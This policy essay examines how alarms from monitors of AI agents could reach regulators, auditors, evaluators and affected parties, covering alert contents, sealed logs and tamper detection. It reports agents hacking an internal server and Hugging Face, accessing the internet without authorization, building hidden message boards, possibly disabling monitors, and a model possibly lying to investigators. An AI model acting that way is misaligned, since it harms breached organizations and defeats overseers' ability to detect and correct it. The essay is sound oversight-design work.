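In October 2026, the Trump administration began to demand more. The leaders of its Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials in charge of AI policy, warned all AI companies that "delayed notification" and inadequate corrective action "will not be tolerated" (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). The Force's first case was Anthropic's visa applications.

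It is unclear how the Force would enforce this. It has no statutory authority, according to Stan's *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (2026), and the White House account of its first official meeting on October 15 did not mention any new laws or rules. A company would probably still hesitate to ignore a warning from the director of national intelligence, who chairs the Force. But the published reports of the warning do not define an incident or give a deadline, so a company that wanted to comply would have to guess what to report and when.

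The Force has assigned Emil Michael, a defense undersecretary and one of its vice chairs, to build a reporting system that should give the government early warnings of breaches, hacks, jailbreaks (users' tricks for getting a model to ignore its safeguards) and other problems. The system would cover more than the control incidents in the federal guidance, which exclude actions that an adversary directed.

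Michael's system is the most likely place for an automatic external alert to appear in US policy, because nobody has yet announced how the warnings will reach the government. It could be the first official system for automatic alerts if companies' monitors connect to it directly, but it will be another channel for filed reports if companies have to fill in a form or call a hotline. The Force gave itself 120 days from its first meeting, until about February 12, 2027, to settle how the government should handle AI.

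### The October guidance

The most detailed federal text is still the voluntary guidance that NIST, NSA and CISA issued in October 2026. It sets out ten practices in five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report. It is mainly for organizations that train or evaluate highly capable agents with little human supervision.

Two of the practices ask companies to monitor for unexpected activity and to validate and secure the monitors. Johnson writes that the guidance also recommends outside monitoring tools and warns against relying only on other AI systems to watch and restrain the models under test. This advice conflicts with what METR's president told Congress about standard industry practice. It is also a reason to be cautious about forwarding alarms from an untested monitor, since the recipient would inherit the monitor's mistakes.

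Under the final stage of the guidance, companies should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. It makes sense to keep these practices separate. The affected party in the Medicare case was a government agency, but Hugging Face needed to know what OpenAI's agents had done much more urgently than any regulator did. Under the guidance, companies should also create a channel for outsiders to report incidents to them. Hugging Face could have reported the July attack through such a channel if it had known whose agents were responsible.

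None of this reporting is automatic. NSA (2026), announcing the guidance, describes companies that recognize, triage and contain an incident "and then report". A person would therefore have examined the alarm before the government heard about it. But the agencies also advise companies to consult all ten practices throughout an incident, so they presumably don't want companies to finish everything else before reporting.

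The guidance leaves much of the judgment to companies. It calls for each company to set criteria and severity scores for control incidents and near misses, but lists severity scores as an area for future work.

Even the basic definition of a control incident varies slightly. Under the guidance, an event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the company, but NSA's announcement describes control incidents as significant actions "with real-world impacts". The OpenAI agents' takeover of an internal server would qualify under the guidance, but a company could read the announcement as excluding it. The guidance should take precedence because it contains the formal definition, and any binding rule based on it should copy that definition.

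### Bills in Congress

Several proposals in Congress would give the federal government stronger powers. The FRONTIER Act includes incident reporting, and Senator Edward Markey has proposed a federal board to investigate AI incidents. Neither had become law by the end of November 2026.

Merken and Scarcella describe a bill meant to require companies to disclose dangerous behavior, such as attempts to evade human oversight. Its sponsor called it a "catch-it-early and sound-the-alarm bill". A reporting rule triggered by behavior would match what monitors detect much more closely than the state laws do. It might have covered the unauthorized internet access that OpenAI's staff saw in May, but the company would still have had to decide that the agent was trying to evade oversight and not just taking a shortcut.

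An investigation board could establish why an alarm failed to prevent an incident and whether the company had ignored similar alarms. Investigations usually start after the damage is done, so a board would complement a desk that receives alarms but could not replace it.

### What GovAI would change

GovAI argues that the current rules do not reliably ensure that companies report incidents, that independent investigators examine them, or that the rest of the industry learns from them. The public learned of the recent cases from outside researchers, government evaluators, the companies that agents had breached, and the AI companies' own disclosures. Several jurisdictions already had reporting laws, so one would have expected at least some of the cases to become public through those laws.

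The brief recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses. This would help, but its effect would depend on which outcomes an event must nearly cause to count. In California, a near miss might mean an event that almost killed someone or almost caused a catastrophe, and stealing code from Hugging Face would still not clearly qualify. It would be simpler to make control incidents reportable, using the federal definition, and then add near misses to those. This would produce far more reports, and perhaps a long argument over which uninstructed actions are "significant".

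GovAI also wants the rules to cover incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The need seems greater in the EU, because its rules exclude research models. California already asks on its form whether an incident involved internal use, so it evidently expects some reports of that kind. But the requirement for death, injury or catastrophe excludes most such incidents.

The brief recommends mandatory independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. The EU's rules do not require them. OpenAI voluntarily let METR investigate its models' behavior after the Hugging Face breach. GovAI says such investigations produced concrete lessons but were too limited in scope to answer some important questions. According to Johnson, critics have also questioned why OpenAI and Anthropic rely so heavily on a few little-known nonprofits and private research groups, including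 METR, instead of more established security firms. Being well known seems less important than having legal powers, which would let an investigator ask for records that the company would rather not share.

Two of the brief's less prominent recommendations would make alarms more useful. One is to specify what data companies must preserve, so that an outsider could check weeks later whether someone was right to dismiss an alarm. The other is a more reliable way to tell whose agent did something, which would have helped Hugging Face identify its attacker sooner. The brief also recommends piloting safe harbors, requiring companies to plan fixes, and checking that they make them.

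All these proposals would improve filed reports, but the company would still decide whether an alarm described a near miss. Independent investigators could catch a bad decision later, but only if they learned of the event some other way.

### Fitting automatic alerts into the existing rules

Current policy has no obvious category for automatic alerts. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a set of workshop slides, defines incident reporting as a formal notification to a designated government body about a qualifying event, and information sharing as a continuing exchange of safety knowledge among companies, researchers, governments and civil society. An automatic alert system would run continuously, like information sharing, but send specific warnings in one direction, like incident reporting. NIST lists monitoring, evidence collection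 and incident information sharing as areas for future work, so the categories may change.

A legislature could add automatic alerts to a reporting law, but it should probably keep them separate from formal reports. If every alert counted as a report of a critical safety incident, each false alarm would legally report an incident that never happened, which would give companies another reason to weaken their monitors. An alert could instead start a short deadline for the company to explain what happened, with a formal report due only if the event turned out to be serious. Both sides would also have a record of when the alarm went off, which would settle when the time limit for reporting begins.

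California's law has two provisions that could make automatic alerts binding without a new statute. The first lets Cal OES adopt a regulation that designates a federal law, regulation or guidance document as an alternative to the state's reporting rules, if the federal document is at least roughly as strict and is meant to address catastrophic risk. Under the second, a developer that chooses the alternative violates state law if it fails to follow it. If Cal OES designated future federal reporting standards that included automatic alerts, California could in principle enforce them against companies that opted in, even if the standards were voluntary under federal law.

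The other provision requires a large developer to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it, with the same penalty of up to $1 million per violation. If a company promised in its framework to send certain alarms straight to an outside recipient, quietly disconnecting that recipient could break the law. The company could still change its framework, but it would have to publish any material change and its reasons within 30 days.

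## Choosing who receives the alarm

No single outsider is well placed to receive AI alarms. Recipients with the legal power to act on them tend to be slow or lack expertise, while those who best understand AI agents mostly see only what companies choose to show them. The most promising arrangement is probably an independent desk that has a legal right to receive the alarms, passes serious ones to a regulator, and directly warns anyone whose systems are in danger. No AI company is known to use such a desk, so the case for it rests mainly on the weaknesses of the alternatives.

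A good recipient is independent of the operator, understands what the agent did, keeps secrets, responds within hours and can do something about the problem. The table gives rough judgments of how five recipients compare, assuming each works much as it does today.

| Recipient | Independence | Expertise | Security | Speed | Power to act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulator | High if a law fixes its access; lower if the government promotes or buys AI | Uneven, partly borrowed | Potentially good, but an attractive target | Slow without a dedicated desk | Highest, where the law grants it |
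| Commercial auditor | Low if the company chooses and pays | Strong on company controls, less so on agents' behavior | Usually good | Slow, unless the contract includes live monitoring | Can criticize or resign |
| Nonprofit evaluator | Takes no fee, but needs the company's cooperation | Best on agents' behavior | Improving, with a small staff | Days to weeks | Can publish, within agreed limits |
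| Industry body | Low, because it answers to its members | High | Good if members trust it | Potentially fast | Almost none |
| Affected party | High | Knows its own systems, not the agent | Varies widely | Fastest | Can shut the agent out, but not down |

### Regulators

A law can require the company to send alarms to a regulator, answer its questions and keep records, and the company can't end the relationship because it dislikes the regulator's conclusions. A regulator that receives alarms from every company could also notice when several of them have the same problem.

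A regulator's main weakness is likely to be a lack of expertise. Even the EU's AI Office, which enforces the most detailed AI law, gets technical support from METR, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*. Borrowing experts works well for an investigation that lasts weeks, but less well when someone has to judge an alarm overnight. A disaster agency like Cal OES is used to emergencies, but probably not to deciding whether an AI agent has exceeded its instructions.

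A regulator can also be independent of the company but not of politics. When the White House announced its agreement with AI companies in September 2026, the vice president praised working with them instead of regulating them, as Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*. Companies might be more candid with an agency that takes this approach, but the agency might hesitate to press them about an alarm. A government that is quarreling with a company could instead use a minor alarm against it.

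The conflict is stronger when the government is also a customer. Suppose a defense ministry uses an AI agent to plan supply routes, and a monitor flags the agent for hiding a failed step. The ministry needs to know, but it may also want to keep using the agent, so it could pressure the regulator to accept an innocent explanation. It might also be interested in alarms about hacking because it wants a model that is good at it.

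This could soon be a practical problem in the United States. Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary who is building the federal early-warning system, works for a department that buys AI. Nothing suggests that he would misuse the warnings, but the office that receives alarms should not also buy the systems. A second body, such as an inspector general or a legislature's auditor, should be able to see what the office received and how it responded. If some alarms come from classified systems, that body will need security clearances, which would rule out most nonprofits and all foreign regulators.

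Choosing a recipient is also harder when a company operates in several countries. An American company's agent might break into an Australian website during a test that a contractor is running in a third country. Sending every alarm to every government would make leaks more likely, and some of those governments are rivals. It would be more workable to send the alarm to a lead regulator in the country where the people who can stop the agent work, and to require that regulator to tell the affected country within a fixed time.

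The lead regulator might still delay for diplomatic reasons, or to protect a company its government values. It might also lack permission to share the report, since California's law doesn't list foreign governments as recipients of its reports. The affected organization should therefore get its own warning, without waiting for one government to inform another.

### The auditors promised under the White House Accord

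A large professional firm has some advantages as a recipient. It is used to keeping clients' secrets and can hire staff faster than a government agency or a small nonprofit. Some security firms already watch clients' networks around the clock, so one of them could probably set up a desk for AI alarms quickly. The usual objection is that the company running the AI system would be the client paying the firm.

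Six companies are about to hire auditors of this sort. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. The Accord had no deadlines when the companies signed it on September 29, but they have since agreed to some, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026). By December 31, 2026, each company is supposed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timeline for technical safety controls. By January 31, 2027, it should have minimum internal standards for those controls and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance. None of these deadlines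 is for completing the audits.

Each company hires its own auditor, and presumably chooses and pays it. Factories in Gujarat did the same, and their auditors became much more honest when the factories could no longer choose them.

The auditors will probably not see live alarms. The title of Stan's article suggests that auditors will monitor model safety, but under the commitments the internal team does that, and the company promises only to hire an auditor. A company could still offer its auditor a live feed, and the contracts may be more specific than the commitments. Without a contract clause that provides a live feed, an auditor would most likely learn about an alarm weeks or months later, if at all.

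Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the deal and asks who audits the auditors. The question is fair, although her firm sells accredited AI assessments and could benefit from stricter requirements. Even an honest auditor can be too close to a client. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI hired advisers including CrowdStrike to validate its findings and help identify changes to its technology, policies and procedures. That is a sensible way to recover from a breach, but if the same advisers later had to judge an alarm that those changes failed to prevent, they would partly be judging their own advice.

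The White House has considered giving the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. If it does, it could assign the auditors, pay them from a common fund and decide whether they receive alarms. These changes would cost little compared with the audits.

### METR's access to OpenAI

Among outsiders, METR probably has the most experience with the behavior that these alarms report. For its *Frontier Risk Report* of May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave it access to their most capable internal models and extensive non-public information. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR (2026) argues in a progress report that periodically assessing a whole company is more promising than assessing a single model at release. An evaluator that does this would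 know about a company's earlier incidents when a new alarm arrived. OpenAI's on-call staff may not have had that knowledge in June.

METR's investigation of the Hugging Face breach shows how much of this depends on the company's terms. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes those terms in unusual detail. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for another research group, Redwood Research, but was under contract to METR. They reached an agreement with OpenAI on July 29, eight days after the company publicly disclosed the breach.

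OpenAI planned for the investigators to spend two days on its premises, then invited them back twice, for a total of six days. OpenAI set the period they would examine, June 26 to July 13, and the two sides agreed on seven questions, including one OpenAI had asked to add. METR took no payment, but it used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models to analyze the evidence.

The investigators started with about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. By the end they had around 1,300, covering the vast majority of the agents that used the main message board. They also spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers, and they describe the staff as forthcoming. A company that wants outside scrutiny can give investigators a lot of access in a few weeks.

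The investigators still could not run the model that did most of the hacking, because OpenAI had deactivated it and cut off even its own researchers' access. They could request data from OpenAI's infrastructure but could not search for it themselves. The transcripts were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved in the breach, to read much of them. It made errors that they did not catch for some time, and they could not rule out that it had lied to them. OpenAI could also redact any non-public information from the published report. The investigators say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

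METR had recently set out what an independent investigator should have. According to The Decoder, its list included the ability to run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behavior. At OpenAI, METR got most of the transcripts and the interviews. The agreed scope did not cover how the behavior arose in training.

The most important exclusion for anyone designing an alarm system is the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards. The June 27 alert and the July 7 restart both fell within the dates OpenAI had set, but the investigators had no mandate to judge whether staff should have stopped the run or whether the restart was safe. They were also not supposed to assess OpenAI's own investigation or its planned fixes. Their account therefore contains detail about what the agents did but almost nothing about how well the company responded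 to its alarms.

Wijk and colleagues also worried that their report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. They write that this concern influenced some decisions about drafting, editing and redaction, though they stand by their conclusions. Most investigators in their position would probably not have disclosed that influence. A nonprofit that received alarms on these terms would have the same worry each time it considered challenging a company.

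Security is another concern with a small organization. METR (2026) disclosed that in March an attacker stole a key to one developer's public models and used about $600,000 worth of credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice partly because its normal work involves heavy use and many spurious errors. In May, while attackers were probing its systems, it accidentally left a database vulnerable to a bug that could have exposed some sensitive model data. An independent security researcher found the bug, and METR believes no attacker used it.

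METR says it keeps its most sensitive material, including information about companies' internal incidents, behind stricter barriers, and that neither attack reached it. It has since hired a security lead and separated its public systems from its internal ones. An AI company can't easily use these incidents to argue that alarms are safer kept inside the company, given what happened to OpenAI's own servers in July. But a nonprofit that collected alarms from every major developer would be a much more attractive target than METR is now, and would need a larger security budget.

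### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Employees who talk to an outside evaluator can be in a difficult position, even when their company welcomes the evaluator. In early October 2026, news broke that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Forlini (2026), in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR.

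OpenAI said an investigation found that the three researchers had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not disclose the details or link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) quotes the company saying the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

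The researchers gave a different account. Korbak said OpenAI told him orally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, but that it had given her that access for recruiting and had not completed her request to remove it. Balesni said the three lost their jobs for putting safety ahead of OpenAI's near-term corporate interests. Their joint letter said he had taken care to remove sensitive details from materials before sharing them. The three also denied leaking concerns about one of OpenAI's models to the press.

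The public evidence can't settle who is right. OpenAI may have had good reasons that it can't discuss, and a company has to be able to discipline people who mishandle secrets, even when they share them with an auditor. Even in Korbak's account, the issue was how he communicated with METR, not the fact that he did. Nobody has shown that OpenAI fired anyone for passing on an alarm, and METR had published its findings more than a month before.

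The dispute reveals a weakness in any outside channel that depends on the company's permission. The company decides afterward what it had permitted, and it can remove the outsider's main contact without explaining why in public. In their letter, the researchers said they feared OpenAI would use the firings to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access. Even if OpenAI does neither, and even if it behaved entirely properly, some employees will presumably be more guarded with outsiders.

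An automatic external alert would not need an employee to send it, but someone inside the company would soon have to answer the recipient's questions. The agreement should state in writing what that person may discuss, and someone outside the company should review any attempt to discipline them for answering.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members, as of May 2026, were Amazon, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 they signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information with one another. According to the Forum's issue brief of May 2026, the information must concern weaknesses in models, threats from people trying to steal or manipulate models, or capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients can use it only for safety and security, for example to improve their monitoring.

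Competitors' safety teams may be best able to use a warning quickly. Wijk and colleagues mention that other companies' agents have also set up improvised message boards. If OpenAI had described its message board to the Forum in May, other members could have searched their own systems for similar ones. The brief says that sharing has led to concrete safety improvements at member companies, though it gives no examples.

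The Forum has limits as a recipient of alarms, because it can't make a member pause a test and the members decide what to share. Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord but were not on the Forum's list of members. The Forum's agreement also seems to have been written with attackers and dangerous capabilities in mind. An agent that breaks out of a test might count, because the brief gives "model autonomy" as an example of a dangerous capability, but a company could easily decide that it doesn't.

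The brief argues that companies should often share near misses, false positives and other early signals voluntarily instead of reporting them formally. It warns that companies will share less with one another if that triggers a duty to report to the government. The concern is reasonable, and a law could address it by exempting what companies tell the Forum. But nearly every alarm is an early signal, so following the brief's advice would leave most alarms with the Forum, the recipient that has the least power to act.

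The Forum also wants reporting deadlines that leave time for thorough analysis, because early reports can be unreliable. But OpenAI's delay in telling Australia about the Medicare breach shows the drawback of waiting for certainty, and an alert that reports only that a monitor went off doesn't need thorough analysis. The brief's warning that a body able to receive reports may not be able to respond to them is more persuasive, and it applies to every recipient here.

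### Warning the affected party

When an agent has entered an organization's systems, that organization has the strongest reason to act and can often do so immediately. Hugging Face cut the agents off from its infrastructure on July 13 without knowing whose they were. Legal IT Insider's *The five-day gap* reports that Hugging Face had logged more than 17,000 events and suspected a leading AI company, but could not identify the model. With an earlier warning, Hugging Face would have known whom to call to stop the agents at their source.

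OpenAI could not have sent that warning during the attack, because it did not yet know what its agents were doing. The Medicare breach is a better argument for alerting the affected party. OpenAI knew about it for weeks, and the agency that ran the website was the obvious organization to tell, with no need for a regulator to decide anything first.

Sending the alarm only to the affected party has several drawbacks. That party may be a small organization with no secure way to receive a description of its vulnerability. A false warning could lead it to shut down a service that people depend on. It might also sue, so the company's lawyers will want to review the warning closely. And many alarms go off before an agent has reached anyone outside the company. On June 27, for example, the known problem was inside OpenAI's network, and nobody could have guessed that Hugging Face would be the target.

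Notifying the affected party therefore needs a separate, narrower rule. Once a company has good reason to think its agent has entered someone else's system without permission, it should tell that system's owner directly, even if it is still investigating.

### Combining recipients

A screening desk could offset some of these weaknesses. It would receive alarms from every company, discard the obvious mistakes and pass serious cases to the regulator. Its staff would become experienced at reading alarms, and the regulator would not have to sort through them all. A nonprofit like METR could run the desk if a law guaranteed its access and its funding came from public money or a mandatory fee on all large developers. It could then criticize a company without worrying about whether it would be invited back.

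The desk would also be one more place where someone could wrongly dismiss an alarm. To reduce this risk, the desk should keep the alarms it discards so that the regulator can check a sample. Any alarm the desk hasn't decided on within a day should go to the regulator anyway.

Alarms about some events, such as an agent gaining administrator control of a shared server, should skip the screening. Only six days passed between OpenAI's discovery of its compromised server and the break-in at Hugging Face, so even a one-day delay for screening could have left a regulator too little time to confirm the problem. The desk should therefore be able to call the company and warn anyone in danger while the regulator decides whether to use its powers, including any power to stop the system.

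Sending each alarm to several recipients would make it harder for any one of them to suppress it. But each copy could leak, and each recipient might assume that another was dealing with the problem. If a law requires several copies, it should name one recipient that has to respond.

Commercial auditors and the Forum would be more useful in supporting roles. An auditor that the company did not choose could regularly check, without needing a live feed, that every important system has a monitor and that its alarms reach the desk. After an incident, the Forum could share the technical lessons in enough detail for other companies to look for the same problem in their own systems.

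## Deciding what is sent and keeping it confidential

A company can send an alarm outside without revealing its secrets. At first the recipient only needs to know whom to call and how urgently, and about a dozen short fields are enough for that. The evidence behind the alarm, mostly logs of what the agent read, wrote and did, is far more sensitive, but most of it can stay sealed until the recipient has a reason to look.

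### The first notice

The recipient needs five facts immediately: when the monitor raised the alarm, which system is involved, what type of behavior the monitor flagged, how severe the behavior looks, and whether it is continuing. Monitoring software can fill in all of these, so no employee can soften the wording.

Templates for incident reports call for much more. Sidhu and colleagues compared templates from the European Commission, the OECD (a group of mostly rich countries) and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research center at Georgetown University. The OECD and CSET want detailed information about causes from the start. The Commission at first asks only what went wrong and the likely cause, and leaves the root cause for the final report. An automatic alert should leave out causes because the monitor doesn't identify them. The number of people affected can usually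 wait too.

The Commission also asks when the incident started, ended and was detected, but it doesn't formally define these dates. The "end" could be when the company fixed the system or when the harm stopped. An alert needs only the time the behavior began and the time the monitor detected it, each marked as known, estimated or unknown. The recipient could then see how much of any delay came from slow detection.

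Severity is harder to grade because the industry has no standard scale. NIST, NSA and CISA suggest it can depend on what the agent did and how much the action affected internal or external systems. A monitor can grade the action from a fixed list, but will often have to mark the effects "unknown".

The type of behavior should also come from a fixed list. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on incident reporting for AI agents, recommends replacing narrative with broad categories, so that each contains enough reports. A category with only one report could reveal which company sent it. But broad categories work badly for new behavior, and the message board that OpenAI's staff saw in May would probably have gone under "other". The list also has to cover more than hacking, since the federal guidance gives unauthorized payments and misuse of physical equipment as examples of control incidents.

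Shared categories can help a recipient connect alerts from different companies without reading anyone's logs. In November 2026, CISA revised its cyberattack reporting form partly for this reason, as Pogorelec (2026) reports in *CISA tweaks cyber incident form to spot attacks that might be linked*. The new form includes detail from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of attackers' techniques, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*.

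Suppose the agent that opened a password file while fixing a bug has now used one of the passwords. This is what a fictional company's alert might contain:

| Field | Content | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|
| Alert number | 0412 | Trade secrets, slightly: how many alarms the company has had |
| Company and contact | Example AI, on-call safety desk, 555-0142 | Nothing sensitive |
| Monitor raised the alarm | March 9, 2027, 02:14:07 UTC (known) | Nothing sensitive |
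| Behavior began | March 9, 2027, 02:11 UTC (estimated) | Nothing sensitive |
| System | Coding agent, model K7, run 88213 | Trade secrets: the existence of an unreleased model |
| Setting | Internal use | Nothing sensitive |
| Type of behavior | Used a password not issued for the task | Nothing by itself |
| Limit crossed | Logged in to a server outside the permitted list | An unpatched flaw, if the field names the server |
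| Provisional severity | 3 out of 5; effects unknown | Nothing sensitive |
| Continuing? | Yes, at 02:14:07 UTC | An unpatched flaw: an attacker would learn that there is an opening right now |
| Outside parties affected | Unknown | Users or other victims, if the field names them |
| Monitor | Password monitor, version 12 | Trade secrets, and clues for evading the monitor |
| Evidence | Sealed log 88213-C, fingerprint 9c417be2 | Nothing while the log stays sealed |

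The alert has no free-text field. An engineer describing the same event might have added that the agent was working on a named customer's complaint when it found the password in a backup that a server bug had left readable. That would expose the customer and an unpatched flaw.

### Four ways to provide evidence

In many cases the recipient will call, learn that someone has stopped the agent, and need nothing more. If the explanation is unconvincing, the company can provide evidence in four ways:

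| Method | What it protects | What it hides |
|---|---|---|
| Sending full logs | The record, because the company no longer has the only copy | Only what nobody logged, though important lines are easy to miss |
| Sending a summary | Users, trade secrets and flaws, if the writer is careful | Whatever the writer omitted or misunderstood |
| Holding sealed logs | The record and its contents | Everything until someone opens them, and whatever nobody logged |
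| Inspection on site | The contents, because nothing leaves the building | Whatever the company doesn't show the inspectors |

Full logs are the most useful evidence but also the most dangerous to send. A complete log of OpenAI's July incident could have given the recipient many of the company's stored secrets. Removing names does not fully protect the data. Sidhu and colleagues cite research showing that attackers can still recover sensitive information from pseudonymized or aggregated data.

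A summary is much safer to send, but it lets the company decide what to disclose, and Cruise's reports showed how a summary can omit the most important fact. An on-site inspection suits material that should never leave the company's premises, such as a model's weights. But inspections take time to arrange, so they are little help when an agent is already misbehaving.

Sealed logs are a reasonable compromise. As the agent works, software encrypts each log entry and stores a copy where the company can't delete it. It also computes a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the entry. The alert includes a hash of the log so far. If the recipient later needs to know what happened between 02:05 and 02:20, it can open those entries and leave the rest sealed. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a similar design that encrypts contents by default and can disclose one event at a time.

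A simpler option is for the company to keep the log and send out only its fingerprint. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) explains that this can prove a record existed in a particular form by a particular time and that nobody has changed it since. But the company could still destroy the log, as TEPCO destroyed its inspection records, and nobody can reconstruct a log from its fingerprint. For serious alarms, someone outside the company should therefore hold a sealed copy.

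Deciding who should hold the key to the log is hard, because a company with the only key can refuse to open the log, but if only the recipient has the key, the company has to trust the recipient to respect the conditions. One solution is to split the key among the company, the recipient and an independent custodian, so that any two of them can open the log together. The custodian would help the recipient open the log if, for example, the company had missed a deadline to explain the alarm or an outside organization had reported a matching attack. The custodian would have to be available at night, or the arrangement would be no faster than an inspection.

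### Live data or data on request: the offshore drilling debate

US officials have debated whether a regulator should hold an industry's live data or just be able to ask for it. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement (BSEE), which regulates offshore drilling, looked into remote real-time monitoring, in which rigs send sensor readings ashore as they work. A 2014 BSEE report included the idea of a government monitoring center for the Gulf of Mexico.

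BSEE asked the National Academies for advice, and in 2016 their expert committee rejected the center as "not warranted" in *Application of Remote Real-Time Monitoring to Offshore Oil and Gas Operations*. The committee predicted that the center would not be effective at that time, citing staffing, the legal environment and the limits of the technology. It also thought a single list of things to monitor would be impractical because wells differed so much.

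The National Academies raised two other problems that apply to AI. Remote data can lack context that people on the rig have. More connections also increase cybersecurity risk, especially for older control systems that weren't designed to be online.

The committee still wanted the regulator to use the data. It recommended that companies decide what to monitor based on each well's risk, and suggested that BSEE visit their monitoring centers to check that they were following their own plans. Inspectors could also study the data before going out to a rig, though the committee doubted this would reduce the number of trips.

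Under its *Real-Time Monitoring (RTM)* policy, BSEE has each company write its own monitoring plan and provide the data on request. The rule required an automatic, continuous system to record the controls of the blowout preventer (the valves that seal a well in an emergency), the handling of fluids on the rig, and conditions down the well, and to send the data to the company's onshore staff. This list of what to record comes from Owl Cyber Defense, which sells security products to the industry. According to Nix (2019), in *Securing BSEE real-time monitoring for offshore oil & gas operations*, the requirement took effect in April 2019 and covered the riskier types of well, including those with extreme pressure or heat.

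The committee's reasoning is a good argument against giving a regulator a live feed of everything AI agents do. Anthropic alone had hundreds of millions of transcripts to review, and an outsider would lack the context to understand many of them. The argument may be somewhat weaker now than in 2016, because AI models can read far more than a team of inspectors could. The committee also heard a lot from the industry, which had an obvious interest in keeping control of its data.

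But a regulator that relies on requests has to know when to make one. An AI incident can be harder to notice than a blowout; OpenAI missed the Medicare breach for weeks. For AI, it would make more sense to send the short alert automatically and the evidence on request. Anthropic found one incident about seven months after it happened, so companies should probably keep their sealed logs for at least a year to ensure the evidence still exists when it is requested.

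### How a recipient can tell that something is missing

The recipient of an alert has to be sure that it is genuine and that no other alert has gone missing. A digital signature, which only the holder of a secret key can produce, shows who sent the message and whether anyone has changed it. Each message can also include the fingerprint of the previous one, so that the recipient can detect a gap. Anyone who altered an old alert would then have to rewrite every later one, and the recipient would already have copies of the originals.

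Numbering the messages lets the recipient notice when one is missing. If 0411 and 0413 arrive, the recipient knows to ask for 0412. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes an audit log whose checking software distinguishes a missing number from an altered record. This is useful because a network fault may explain a missing number but is a less likely explanation for an altered record.

Numbering the alerts exposes a missing one only when a later one arrives. A regular "still running" signal that includes the number of the last alert sent lets the recipient notice the gap sooner. The signal should also include how many systems the monitor is watching, so that the recipient can ask about a drop, such as from 400 to 250. If the signal stops for 15 minutes, the recipient should call the company. The recipient should treat an unexplained silence as an alert, because an agent may have disabled the monitor.

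These methods all fail if an event never enters the log. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, proves under a simple model that signatures and linked fingerprints cannot show that a company's own log is complete, because a log with an omission passes the same checks. The paper cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and false entries in a log that an agent's own software kept. Checking the linked fingerprints exposed none, but comparing the log with one kept outside that software exposed all 28.

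The remedy is a second record that neither the agent nor the team running it can write to. In one of Zhao's constructed examples, an agent's log lists three emails and passes verification, but the company's mail gateway shows that the agent sent four. The federal guidance already advises companies to route any network access that agents need through a monitored gateway, so some may already have a suitable record. The recipient could compare a random day's gateway records with the agents' logs.

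*HANSARD* (2026) proposes a more ambitious version, with separate recorders at five points, including every call to a model, every use of a tool and every message between agents. Numbering the records at each point would make a missing record show up as a gap in the sequence. The recorders would still miss any route that nobody thought to watch, such as the package server that OpenAI's agents used as a message board.

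### A chance to comment, without a veto

The company should have a fixed period to explain an alert, starting when the alert goes out so that the explanation doesn't delay it. If the company could comment first, the alert would in effect become a report that the company files.

The company could reply to an alarm in two steps. Within 30 minutes, the on-call engineer would tell the recipient whether the agent is still running and whether anyone outside the company is in danger. OpenAI now gives its own staff the same amount of time to show that a flag is false. Within 12 hours, the company would add any context it wanted considered, leaving a screening desk time to read it before undecided alarms go to the regulator at the one-day limit. If the agent is still running, the recipient should be free to act without waiting for either reply.

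The comment should be a separate, signed entry that leaves the original alert unchanged. Similarly, the US nuclear regulator lets a plant retract a mistaken telephone notice but keeps the original text alongside the retraction.

A useful comment also has to be specific enough to check. Zhao requires a claim about an agent to identify the policy, the actions and period it covers, the records that would settle it, and who writes those records. So a comment should say "Version 3 of the task policy let run 88213 log in to that server, and the access system recorded the permission on March 8" rather than "The agent had permission." If the access system's record has been lost, the recipient should treat the question as unresolved rather than take the loss as proof of wrongdoing, and should ask separately why the record is gone.

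Lawyers may advise the company to say nothing, because a hasty explanation could turn out to be wrong and be used in court. The law should therefore protect honest comments at least as well as it protects the alerts. If the company still doesn't comment, its silence could be one of the conditions for opening the sealed log.

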